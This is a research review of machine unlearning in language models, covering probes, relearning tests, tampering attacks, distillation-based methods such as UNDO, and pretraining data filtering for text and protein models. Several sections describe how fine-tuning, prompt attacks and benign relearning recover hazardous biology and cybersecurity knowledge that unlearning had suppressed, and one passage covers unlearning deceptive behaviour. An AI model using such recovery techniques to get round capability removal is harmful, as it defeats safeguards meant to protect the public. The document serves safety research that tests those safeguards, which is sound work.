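Better-connected prompts leaked more under WHP, but under GA+KL they leaked less in all eight combinations of subject and model. Shah and colleagues suggest that connected facts share many weights, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly, while WHP only hides the answers. Both relationships are weak; a correlation of −0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in recall.

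### Does connectedness cause the leak?

To test for causation, Shah and colleagues rewrote prompts to raise or lower their scores. Raising the score increased factual recall from 0.11 to 0.69 under WHP and reduced it from 0.13 to 0.04 under GA+KL. Lowering the score reduced recall from 0.74 to 0.12 under WHP and increased it from 0.37 to 0.62 under GA+KL.

The rewrites changed more than connectedness. One turned "Hermione cast a spell to protect her friends during the battle" into a sentence that names the spell, the friends and the battle, which gives the model several facts to repeat. Repeating them could count as recall, because the language models that judged the replies were told to estimate what share of each reply was verifiable, without seeing the question or a correct answer.

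This can't explain why recall went down under GA+KL, but other figures make that reversal look less certain. Before any rewriting, recall under GA+KL was higher for the high-scoring prompts (0.37) than for the low-scoring ones (0.13), the opposite of what a negative correlation would suggest. Prompts that appealed to authority also had the highest average connectedness scores, and they produced more recall than direct questions in all eight GA+KL models. The negative correlation appears when Shah and colleagues compare prompts within each style. The direction of the correlation therefore seems to depend on which prompts are compared, as well as on the unlearning method.

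### What an AUC of 0.834 means here

Shah and colleagues also trained simple statistical models to predict whether a reply would be factual. The best one reached an AUC of 0.834 on prompts that weren't in its training data. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen factual reply than to a randomly chosen non-factual one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

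Much of that score may come from easy distinctions. The predictor's inputs also included the unlearning method, the model's size, the subject and the prompt style. The 28,800 cases are 2,400 prompts put to four models in three versions each, one of which is the original model before unlearning. Original models recall far more than unlearned ones, so a predictor could score well above 0.5 from the version alone.

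Three other measures of connectedness, which almost duplicate the main score (correlations of 0.97 or more), each had an AUC of about 0.51 when used alone. This is partly because connectedness is related to the outcome in opposite ways for different methods, and these relationships cancel out when the data are combined. So a prompt's connectedness is of little use to someone who doesn't already know how the chosen method behaves.

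The more realistic test was to train the predictor on one subject and apply it to the other. The AUC was 0.69 for senators and 0.65 for Harry Potter, compared with 0.80 for the same type of predictor on familiar subjects. Even this test used results from models that had already been through the same two unlearning methods. For a new method, a developer would have to apply it to some models first to find out the direction of the relationship.

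### A score that holds across methods

The best counterexample to all this inconsistency is a score based on circuits, the connections inside a model that matter most for a particular answer. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, find the circuit for each example and compare it with two reference circuits, one typical of examples that are easy to unlearn and one typical of hard examples. If s_E and s_H are its similarities to the easy and hard references, then

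difficulty = (1 − s_E) / [(1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H)]

which is near 0 for an example that resembles the easy ones and near 1 for one that resembles the hard ones. Easy examples relied more on connections in the early and middle layers, and hard ones on connections close to the output.

They tested the score on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, by choosing easier and harder forget sets and unlearning each one. These are the results, where higher means more forgetting:

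| Method | Hard set | Default set | Easy set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 33.2 | 43.4 | 50.4 |
| NPO | 35.7 | 54.0 | 57.9 |
| SimNPO | 47.9 | 65.5 | 67.3 |
| UNDIAL | 57.9 | 68.3 | 68.6 |

The order is the same for all four methods, a result no other predictor has produced. The score is much better at finding hard examples than easy ones. On average, the hard sets differ from the default set by 14.1 points and the easy sets by only 3.3. Cheng and colleagues give just one score from before unlearning, so it isn't clear how much of the gap existed beforehand.

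The method also depends partly on unlearning. To find the reference circuits, Cheng and colleagues ran gradient difference repeatedly and looked for examples that it consistently removed or failed to remove. So the score partly uses the results of one unlearning method to predict those of others. This could still be useful, because a developer could first run a method that needs little compute and use the results to plan one that needs more.

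But it may not measure a general property that other researchers would recognise as difficulty. Cheng and colleagues compared it with Memory Removal Difficulty, which measures how little an example's probability changes after a small change to the weights. The two scores had a correlation of −0.27, so examples that are hard on one measure tend, if anything, to be easy on the other.

### Could a prediction replace a test?

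A predictor could replace testing only if it worked on a skill, a model and a method not used to develop it. No predictor has passed such a trial. The circuit score worked with new methods, but on facts about invented authors and on film recommendations rather than on skills. Of the measures here with supporting evidence from skills, only total variance has not been contradicted by a later result, mainly because nobody seems to have tested it again.

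Prediction also wouldn't save much work at this scale. For the PopQA experiments, Borisiuk and colleagues report that unlearning with four methods took about an hour and a half on one graphics processor, while scoring the results took about nine hours. A developer who wants to know what the training will do can therefore usually just run it. Predictors are more useful for choosing what to test. Frequent facts, prompts full of names, and examples with hard circuits are sensible places to look first for knowledge that survived.

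## Is the skill gone, or only hidden?

In the random-label experiments, the skill seems to be mostly hidden. After the forgetting stage, Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 2's activations. The probes still distinguished right answers from wrong ones, even on tasks where the model's own choices had become random.

The most direct check would be to inspect the weights for the skill, but nobody can do this for a language model yet. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* does it for a two-layer network that is simple enough to inspect. For larger models, researchers rely on probes and relearning tests.

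### What the probes found

A linear probe is about the simplest classifier there is. In this experiment, each input was a question together with a right or wrong answer. Write h for the model's activations on that text. The probe computes

w·h + b

and labels the answer right if the result is positive. Training the probe changes only w and b, and the language model stays as it is. Since the probe can only take a weighted sum, it can't do much reasoning of its own. If it succeeds, the model has probably already done most of the work of separating right answers from wrong ones.

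Zhang and colleagues trained the probes on the training questions and scored them on the test questions, using activations from the fifth-to-last layer. The probes' accuracy was nearly the same after pretraining, after fine-tuning on the right answers and after training on random labels. Most other layers gave similar results. The researchers conclude that random labels cause "at best a shallow forgetting".

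The strength of this evidence depends on the baseline. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) explains that a successful probe sets a lower limit on what the activations contain only if its accuracy is compared with what a probe would score by other means. All three models that Zhang and colleagues compared had the skill before the forgetting. Their comparison therefore shows that forgetting changed little, but not how much of the probes' accuracy came from the skill. Some of it could come from superficial cues, such as the wording of the answers.

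*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) found a similar pattern in two reasoning models, QwQ and R1. Probes distinguished two contrasting versions of each prompt with 99% accuracy before unlearning and 93–99% afterwards. The direction that separated the two versions barely moved in an early layer, but in a late layer the activations for one version moved to the opposite side. So unlearning seems mainly to have changed what the later layers did with the information.

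But a model with no tendency to deceive could also tell the two versions apart. A probe trained to predict which prompts would make the original model give in did only slightly better than guessing. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the tendency itself survived.

### Why a failed probe proves little

A probe can only detect what appears in the activations, and a model may hold knowledge in its weights that it doesn't use on a given input. RMU, for example, replaces the activations on hazardous text with something close to noise. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) points out that probes on RMU models have low accuracy even though jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge.

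A linear probe may also be too simple to find what the activations do contain. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, demonstrated this with a tiny network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They trained it to stop reporting one of the features and tried to detect that feature in the four numbers. These are the AUC scores, where 0.5 is guessing:

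| Type of probe | Before suppression | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Decision trees | 0.93 | 0.72 |

Someone who used only the linear probe would have concluded that the feature was gone, but decision trees could still detect it. The remaining signal was fragile, though, since with a little added noise the decision trees also did no better than chance.

In another version of the experiment, Samanta and colleagues trained only the output stage. The network's output then revealed almost nothing about the feature (a score of 0.505), but resetting a single number to its earlier value raised the score to 0.815. They don't claim that language models behave the same way, but the example shows that neither an uninformative output nor a failed linear probe proves that a feature has been removed.

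### Splitting the facts in two

Deeb and Roger, whose final version dates from February 2025, start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has forgotten whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If the information is really gone, the weights should be no different, apart from chance, from what they would have been if the other year had been correct. Write θ for the trained weights, U for the unlearning procedure and Y for the answer. Removal is complete if

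I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

No one can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a relearning test:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that reveal nothing about each other. For example, the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain is no help in working out when *Pac-Man* came out.
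2. Use unlearning to make the model forget all of them.
3. Divide the facts at random into two groups, T and V.
4. Train the unlearned model on T, then test it on V.

Because the facts are independent, training on T can't teach the model the facts in V. If its accuracy on V goes up, the weights must still have held those facts.

The main experiments applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Three of the four datasets covered knowledge from pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, MMLU questions from unrelated subjects, and a version of WMDP without near-duplicates. Unlearning used facts written as plain sentences, while relearning and testing used multiple-choice questions.

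Deeb and Roger report the result as

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T)

Among models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the retain set, the recovery rate for knowledge from pretraining was at least 88% with every method. Most of the knowledge had therefore stayed in the weights.

The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing, so 88% slightly overstates how much of the skill was recovered. If the original model scores 65% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 57%, which is 80% of the original accuracy above chance. A model that had lost the skill entirely would still have a recovery rate of 38% by guessing. Correcting for this doesn't change the conclusion.

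Weak unlearning alone does not explain why the knowledge survived. On the historical years, Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, and training on T still brought back most of the forgotten answers. The knowledge also often came back when the loss had no retain term.

### Facts taught by fine-tuning

The fourth dataset gave a different result. It paired random names with random birth years, which no model could have learned beforehand, so Deeb and Roger first fine-tuned Llama 3 on them. After unlearning with gradient difference or wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. A model without this fine-tuning scored at most 31.2% after the same training on T. If the original model answered nearly all the questions correctly, a recovery rate below 35% is close to no recovery. These two methods therefore appear to have removed the birth years, although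 the recovery rate after RMU was still high.

An early version of the paper reported the opposite, that the forgotten information came back, but its dataset accidentally gave some names more than one birthday. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found the mistake, corrected the dataset and reran the experiment. The results for knowledge from pretraining did not change.

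Many unlearning experiments, such as TOFU with its invented authors, use made-up facts that the experimenters have just taught the model. If such facts are easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, a method can do well on TOFU and still fail on the knowledge developers care about. Borisiuk and colleagues' results also suggest that newly taught facts are easier to remove, since Llama forgot popular facts about cities much more thoroughly when it had just been fine-tuned on them.

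It isn't clear why the birthdays were easier to remove. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Another possibility is that the model stores each random pair separately, which would make the pairs easier to remove and prevent training on some from bringing back the others. The historical years are some evidence against this explanation, because they are also isolated numbers and they did come back. One dataset isn't enough to settle the question, and the invented biographies that Krishnan and colleagues included in pretraining would be a good place to repeat the test.

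Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could detect birthdays they knew were hidden. They taught the birthdays to the first half of the layers while keeping the second half fixed, then ran the unlearning on the second half only, so the first half still held the information. The retain set was other people's birthdays, so the unlearning had to hide some birthdays and not others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and training on T quickly raised it to 83%.

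Even so, a low recovery rate doesn't guarantee that the facts were removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on some of them might not recover the rest.

### Copying a model that never had the skill

The split into T and V doesn't work for skills. Any set of Python problems teaches some Python, so a model that gets better at V after training on T may have learned the skill from T. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this and removed questions that depended on skills from their version of WMDP.

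For skills, the useful comparison is between how fast the model relearns the skill and how fast a model that never had it learns it. Lee and colleagues made this comparison in two versions of their copying experiment. In the first, they trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a filtered reference model of the same design on English only. In the second, the filtered reference model learned addition and subtraction but not multiplication or division.

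They then trained the first model to copy the filtered model's outputs on both the wanted and the unwanted material. Matching those outputs is close to the best that any output-based method could achieve. The two models' predictions became almost identical, but when both were trained on Korean, the copy learned it much faster than the filtered model. The arithmetic experiment had the same result.

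Lee and colleagues also trained a model with random starting weights to copy the same outputs. It relearned the skill about as slowly as the filtered model. This is the idea behind using distillation as a remedy. Both copies had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference in how fast they relearned the skill must come from what the first model's weights held before the copying began.

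These models are very small, and half of the first model's pretraining text was in the language that fine-tuning was meant to remove. A skill that appears in only a tiny share of the training data might leave a weaker trace.

### Why behaviour changes first

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of why fine-tuning hides a skill before removing it, in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules when generating text, but they could still interpret text that used them. Their internal representations of those rules stayed intact until the fine-tuning had run for orders of magnitude longer.

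Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to two kinds of change in the weights. With the optimiser they used, each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η, however large the gradient is. If the updates keep pointing the same way, the distance after t steps is about ηt. If they point in random directions, they partly cancel out, and the distance is only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance d is therefore

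d/η for a consistent push, and (d/η)² for random noise.

Halving the learning rate should double the number of steps needed for a change that the training data pushes for directly, and quadruple the number needed for a change caused by accumulated noise. In runs at three learning rates, the change in behaviour followed the first pattern and the loss of representations followed the second. This suggests that the fine-tuning data pushed the model directly to change its outputs, while the representations degraded through accumulated noise.

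The same thing happened with real text. Luo and colleagues trained a model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Its French writing broke down before step 100, but its representations of French only began to deteriorate after step 100. The model recovered French immediately when they put it back into the training data before step 100, but relearned it much less easily when they did so later. They found similar results with English and Turkish, but only limited evidence of the pattern in larger models that write code.

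Training for longer to remove the skill would presumably also wear away any other ability that the fine-tuning data doesn't use, because random noise isn't aimed at the unwanted skill. One way to protect those abilities is to keep the weights close to their original values, but when Luo and colleagues did that, it could also preserve the representations of the deleted rules. Their experiments had no forget term, so a method that targets the representations directly may behave differently.

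### How unlearned models withstand further training

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of unlearned models in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B, saved each model at eight stages, and added one model that another group had released, for a total of 65 models. Then they tried to recover the knowledge in 11 ways. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model's activations or weights.

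This table gives the share of WMDP biology questions that the best version from each method answered correctly. The last column is a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the model's written answers on general topics:

| Method | Asked plainly | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | General writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
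| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Fine-tuning for at most 16 steps undid every method that had left the model useful, and sometimes a single step reversed most of the effect. Prompts alone recovered very little from most of these models, so someone who tested only prompts might have thought the knowledge was gone.

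Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) was the only method that resisted attempts to recover the skill. However, the model's general writing score was 0.12, so it had also lost most of its usefulness. General damage doesn't guarantee resistance, since gradient difference did almost as much harm and the model's biology score still rose to 0.67.

ELM and representation rerouting would look like the best methods in a test without tampering, because both lowered the biology score to about the level of guessing and barely affected general writing. But after tampering, the ELM model's biology score was slightly higher than the original model's had been before any attack.

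### What fine-tuning reveals about unforeseen prompts

These results matter most for open-weight models, but fine-tuning can also help estimate how much knowledge an untried prompt might recover from a model that users can't alter. Che and colleagues found that, on 64 of 65 models, the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks.

They repeated the comparison with a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The researchers who ran the other attacks had no access to it. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. So if fine-tuning doesn't bring a model's knowledge back, a prompt probably won't either.

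This pattern isn't guaranteed to hold, as the five exceptions show. In the table above, the best prompt attack also beat the best tampering attack on the original model. The 65 models aren't independent, because most are successive versions from the same eight training runs and all are based on Llama 3 8B. The proportions could be quite different for another model.

A prompt won't necessarily recover knowledge that fine-tuning brings back. Under representation rerouting, for example, fine-tuning raised the score to 0.66, while the best prompt reached only 0.28.

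Other kinds of tampering seem to predict better which models are most vulnerable to prompt attacks. Pruning, which deletes some weights, and fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text both correlated with the success of the prompt attacks, including the private one.

### Recovery after harmless fine-tuning

Hidden knowledge could also return by accident when people fine-tune a model for ordinary reasons. Earlier research suggested that the risk was highest when the new data covered the same topic as the forgotten material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that the form of the sentences matters more than their topic.

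Researchers tested this on TOFU by making Llama 2 forget ten invented authors. They then fine-tuned the model on one of two sets of questions before asking it for the authors' full names. The first set had other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second had questions in the same style asking for the full names of different authors.

The second set brought back more of the forgotten authors' names with all three unlearning methods. In one comparison, it brought back names after only a few updates, while the first set brought back none. This is surprising because the questions and answers in the first set contain those names.

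Yoon, Hong and colleagues explain this by comparing the loss on different parts of the answer. Unlearning had suppressed the standard phrase that introduces the name more than the name itself. Fine-tuning on similar sentences restored the phrase, and the name came back with it.

Their remedy is to reword the forget set in many ways before unlearning. With gradient ascent, this stopped the names from coming back once the unlearning had run long enough. It also reduced the damage to other knowledge, though the damage remained severe. On questions about the authors the model should have remembered, the ROUGE score was 0.41 with the reworded set and 0.10 with the original.

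The main experiment has the weakness Deeb and Roger identified, because the model had learned about the invented authors through fine-tuning. Yoon, Hong and colleagues also re-examined an earlier benchmark based on real knowledge. After they gave each fine-tuning set the same number of updates, the advantage of on-topic text largely disappeared. For questions about Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text worked about as well as on-topic text. But they measured recovery by how much wording the answers shared with the original model's, so filler text could raise the score just by repairing the model's ability to write normal sentences.

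*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reached a different conclusion with multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning on a few samples related to the forget set fully restored the knowledge, but unrelated samples did not restore it. The two experiments used different unlearning methods and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together, they suggest that harmless fine-tuning can sometimes undo unlearning, but not that it usually does.

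*Beyond Forgetting* also found that relearning one of WMDP's subjects brought back forgotten knowledge of the other. Text about computer security can't teach a model biology, so this is good evidence that unlearning had hidden the model's knowledge of both subjects in a similar way.

### Methods built to resist relearning

Since 2024, researchers have designed methods specifically to withstand relearning, and the best results are much better than those in Deeb and Roger's paper. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the most informative results, because it uses knowledge from pretraining and the same split into T and V.

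Xiao and colleagues first looked at why relearning is so fast. They broke the activations of Llama 3.1 8B down into principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many examples share them. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes these dominant components, and relearning reverses the changes easily. With some simplifying assumptions, they derive that the share of the change that relearning reverses along component k is about

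1 − exp(−c·σ_k²·T)

where σ_k² is the variance along that component, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. A component with a tenth of the variance takes ten times as many steps to recover. This would also explain why training on one half of the facts brings back the other half, since both halves rely on the same dominant components.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the forget loss, which directs the change towards the minor ones. They combined it with CIR, Sondej and Yang's method, which removes dominant components from the updates themselves, and with MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of certain layers as unlike the originals as possible. These are the accuracies on V before and after training on T:

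| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Historical years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

With all three techniques together, relearning brought back about 20% of the original above-chance accuracy in cybersecurity, compared with about 90% for RMU. It brought back 14% for historical years and 4% in biology. The model's MMLU score stayed within about a point of the original 65.1%. This is close to removal as measured by Deeb and Roger's test, and the knowledge came from pretraining, which the methods they tried had failed to remove.

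Most of the improvement comes from CIR. Adding MCU to RMU or MLP Breaking without CIR lowered the scores after relearning by less than four points on the two WMDP subjects. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between the scores before and after relearning, which makes MCU look better than it is. In cybersecurity, CIR without MCU scores 20.2% before relearning, below the 25% expected from guessing, so nearly five points of its 17-point gap could come from returning to the level of guessing.

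The formula also implies that the minor components would eventually come back. Xiao and colleagues argue that the updates along these directions would cancel out across examples, so the components wouldn't return even with unlimited training. That argument is theoretical, and the main results cover only a fixed amount of relearning. Xiao and colleagues haven't tested whether jailbreaks or quantization (storing the weights less precisely) can bring the knowledge back.

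Earlier claims of resistance have often failed when someone tried a stronger attack. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to withstand fine-tuning, and searched widely for attack settings that would defeat it. They recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that some models look robust when the attacker has only retain data, but reveal most of the forgotten content when the attacker also has forget data. With one common optimiser, relearning recovered nothing from any model. A test like that can't show whether a model is robust, so testers should first confirm that the attack works on a model known to be vulnerable.

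A filtered reference model shows how much an attack teaches a model that never had the knowledge. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) includes such a comparison. Its method updates each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting every number separately. Combined with NPO, this method kept the model close to the filtered one throughout relearning, while the model treated with RMU and ordinary updates rebounded sharply. However, the attack used only a tenth of the forget set, so a stronger one might recover more.

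Common methods still do badly in recent tests. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), NPO lowered Zephyr 7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 26%, but a short round of relearning raised it to 51%. *RepSelect* (2026) compared its own method with five common ones on knowledge and behavioural tendencies. The common methods did as well as the new one on a tendency to go along with animal abuse, until relearning completely reversed their effect.

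There is much less evidence about skills. Xiao and colleagues' test depends on independent facts, so their results don't show whether the same techniques could remove the ability to write code. Testing that would require a filtered reference model, like the ones Lee and colleagues trained, that had never learned to program.

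## Do other ways of leaving a capability out hold up better?

Other ways of leaving a capability out hold up much better than fine-tuning, but not indefinitely. In the two cases where researchers have calculated the cost of restoring the capability, it was less than $100 of computing.

Fine-tuning starts from weights that already hold the skill and leaves most of them nearly unchanged. Developers can avoid this by distilling an unlearned model into new weights, by removing the relevant text before pretraining, or by confining what the model learns about the subject to weights they can delete later. All three take something close to a full training run, and only distillation works on a model that already exists.

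### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. When Lee and colleagues distilled a filtered model into a student with random starting weights, the student relearned the missing skill about as slowly as its teacher. A developer who already has a filtered model doesn't need to copy it, so the researchers also tried ordinary unlearned models as teachers.

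Researchers used gradient difference, MaxEnt or RMU to suppress Korean in one model and multiplication and division in another. For each, they then trained a new model of the same design to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs on the original pretraining text. They didn't have to remove the Korean from that text, because the unlearned model's predictions for Korean were useless and the new model learned to make equally useless ones.

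The students relearned the lost skill much more slowly than their teachers did, and some were nearly as slow as a model that had never been trained on the material. For arithmetic, distilling the RMU teacher helped less than distilling the MaxEnt teacher. The RMU teacher scored only 62% on the addition and subtraction it was supposed to keep and still got 6.8% of the multiplication and division right, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher.

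Training a student from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It has three steps:

1. Suppress the skill with an ordinary unlearning method.
2. Make a copy of the unlearned model and damage all its weights.
3. Train the damaged copy to reproduce the undamaged model's outputs, until it has regained at least 95% of that model's performance on the retain set or has been through the pretraining data once.

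The damage in step 2 follows the formula

θ_damaged = (1 − α)·θ_unlearned + α·β·N

where θ stands for the weights and N is random noise of the kind that developers use to start a new model. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to give up, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the copy is a completely new model. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gets a small random number added to it.

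More damage made the skill harder to relearn but took longer to repair. For Korean, resistance rose fairly steadily with α, while for arithmetic it became meaningful only once α reached about 0.55. The value of β mattered much less, and just shrinking the weights could also work. Resistance therefore seems to depend mainly on how much of the old model the damage destroys.

At its strongest, UNDO matched the robustness of a model trained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the compute needed to train that model and required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

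The saving in compute is less certain than the saving in labels. Lee and colleagues measured compute in training steps, but each distillation step also requires running the teacher. If the teacher and student are the same size, that adds roughly a third to the compute, which would bring the total to about 80–107%. The figure also leaves out the compute used to train the original model. UNDO therefore makes most sense for a developer who already has a model, or who can't label a whole pretraining corpus.

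### UNDO on hazardous knowledge

UNDO's results on WMDP were much less impressive than in the Korean and arithmetic experiments, where it clearly offered a better balance between robustness and general ability than other methods. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 2B, a released model with about 2 billion weights. It made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant to relearning, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance.

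The likely reason is that the damaged model got too little retraining. Google trained Gemma 2 2B on 2 trillion tokens, and Lee and colleagues distilled it on 300 million, or 0.015% as many. That was enough to repair only mild damage. With α = 0.25, the MMLU score recovered to 49%, compared with 55% originally. With α = 0.35 it reached only 37%, and with α = 0.6 it stayed at 25%, the score expected from guessing.

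In the small experiments, repairing a model after damage of 0.6 took about 35% of the pretraining corpus for language and 20% for arithmetic. For Gemma, 35% would be 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what Lee and colleagues used. They expect that AI companies could afford this. They may be right, but until somebody tries it, the only evidence that UNDO matches filtering comes from models with 100 million and 300 million weights.

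### Filtering the pretraining data

If developers leave the material out of a model's training data, there is nothing to remove afterwards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public test of this idea for a language model. It trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, aiming to produce models without knowledge of the biology covered by WMDP.

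A separate language model first extracted a list of key terms from the WMDP forget set. Any document with at least two of those terms was treated as suspect. The strong filter removed all suspect documents, about 8.4% of the main pretraining set. A weaker version used a small classifier to identify and keep harmless documents in the last phase of training, when developers typically concentrate on high-quality text. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

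O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities in the models trained on filtered data. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times what the best post-training methods in the comparison withstood. In Che and colleagues' tests, 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo every method that left the model useful.

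Filtering doesn't always remove so much. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering out that text lowered accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to a random baseline and preserved the models' beneficial abilities. If that means a third of the accuracy above chance, the models kept most of the harmful capability.

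O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could use the missing facts when the prompt included them, as it might with a search tool. Circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text, helped with this weakness. But no combination of defenses they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

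Removing whole documents from the training data is imprecise, because an otherwise harmless article can contain a few hazardous sentences and models learn from fragments. GPT-2, for instance, picked up some French from short phrases quoted in English web pages.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. In one version, the model still reads the unwanted tokens but gets no training signal for predicting them. In the other, a placeholder also replaces them, so the model never sees them. The goal was to keep out medical knowledge, as a stand-in for something dangerous, while preserving knowledge of biology. In models with 521 million weights, filtering tokens damaged biology knowledge less than filtering documents did for the same loss of medical knowledge.

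Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, across sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Rathi and Radford worked out how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered model. At the largest size, it needed about 1/7,000 of the compute to match the model trained with token filtering, and about 1/30 to match the one trained with document filtering.

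That measure somewhat favours token filtering, because the method acts directly on the loss for medical tokens, but other tests also suggest that it works. After some instruction tuning, the largest models trained on filtered tokens scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores in biology and other subjects were not noticeably worse. A language model grading their written answers to health questions rated them about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's.

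The factor of 7,000 compares the filtered model with an unfiltered one at an early stage of training, when the unfiltered model is still bad at everything. It doesn't measure how much training it takes to restore the skill, because the filtered model already knows English and a good deal of biology, so an attacker only has to teach it medicine. In Rathi and Radford's own fine-tuning attack, filtering was about ten times more robust than a leading unlearning method.

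### The price of undoing a filter

The most careful estimate of this cost comes from models of proteins rather than text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden ones, much as a text model predicts missing words. Biologists use these models to predict how mutations will affect a protein. Developers usually release the weights, and some already leave viruses out of the training data in case someone uses the model to design a dangerous one.

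In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere tested how well filtering pretraining data works in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein language models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, using the design of the existing ESM-2 family. Their filters ranged from one that removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans to one that removed all viral proteins and their close relatives.

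The filters mainly affected performance on viral proteins. At 650 million weights, the broadest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161, while the loss on other proteins changed by no more than 0.008 at any size. The effect also grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the unfiltered version's score for predicting the effects of viral mutations rose by 0.196, while the score of the version trained without viral proteins rose by only 0.071. The two versions improved by almost the same amount on non-viral proteins.

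But the average for viruses hides large differences between them. This table shows how much filtering changed the largest model's predictions for several virus families. The score is the correlation between the model's ranking of mutations and laboratory measurements:

| Virus family | Laboratory datasets | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Retroviridae (includes HIV) | 6 | −0.342 |
| Flaviviridae (includes dengue) | 3 | −0.294 |
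| Orthomyxoviridae (includes influenza) | 9 | −0.018 |
| Siphoviridae (infect bacteria) | 5 | −0.010 |
| All viral datasets | 31 | −0.124 |

Retroviridae is the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues are confident that the score fell. The result for Flaviviridae comes from three datasets, and its margin of error includes zero. Among families with at least 20 test sequences, retroviruses also accounted for about 77.5% of the damage to the model's ability to fill in hidden amino acids.

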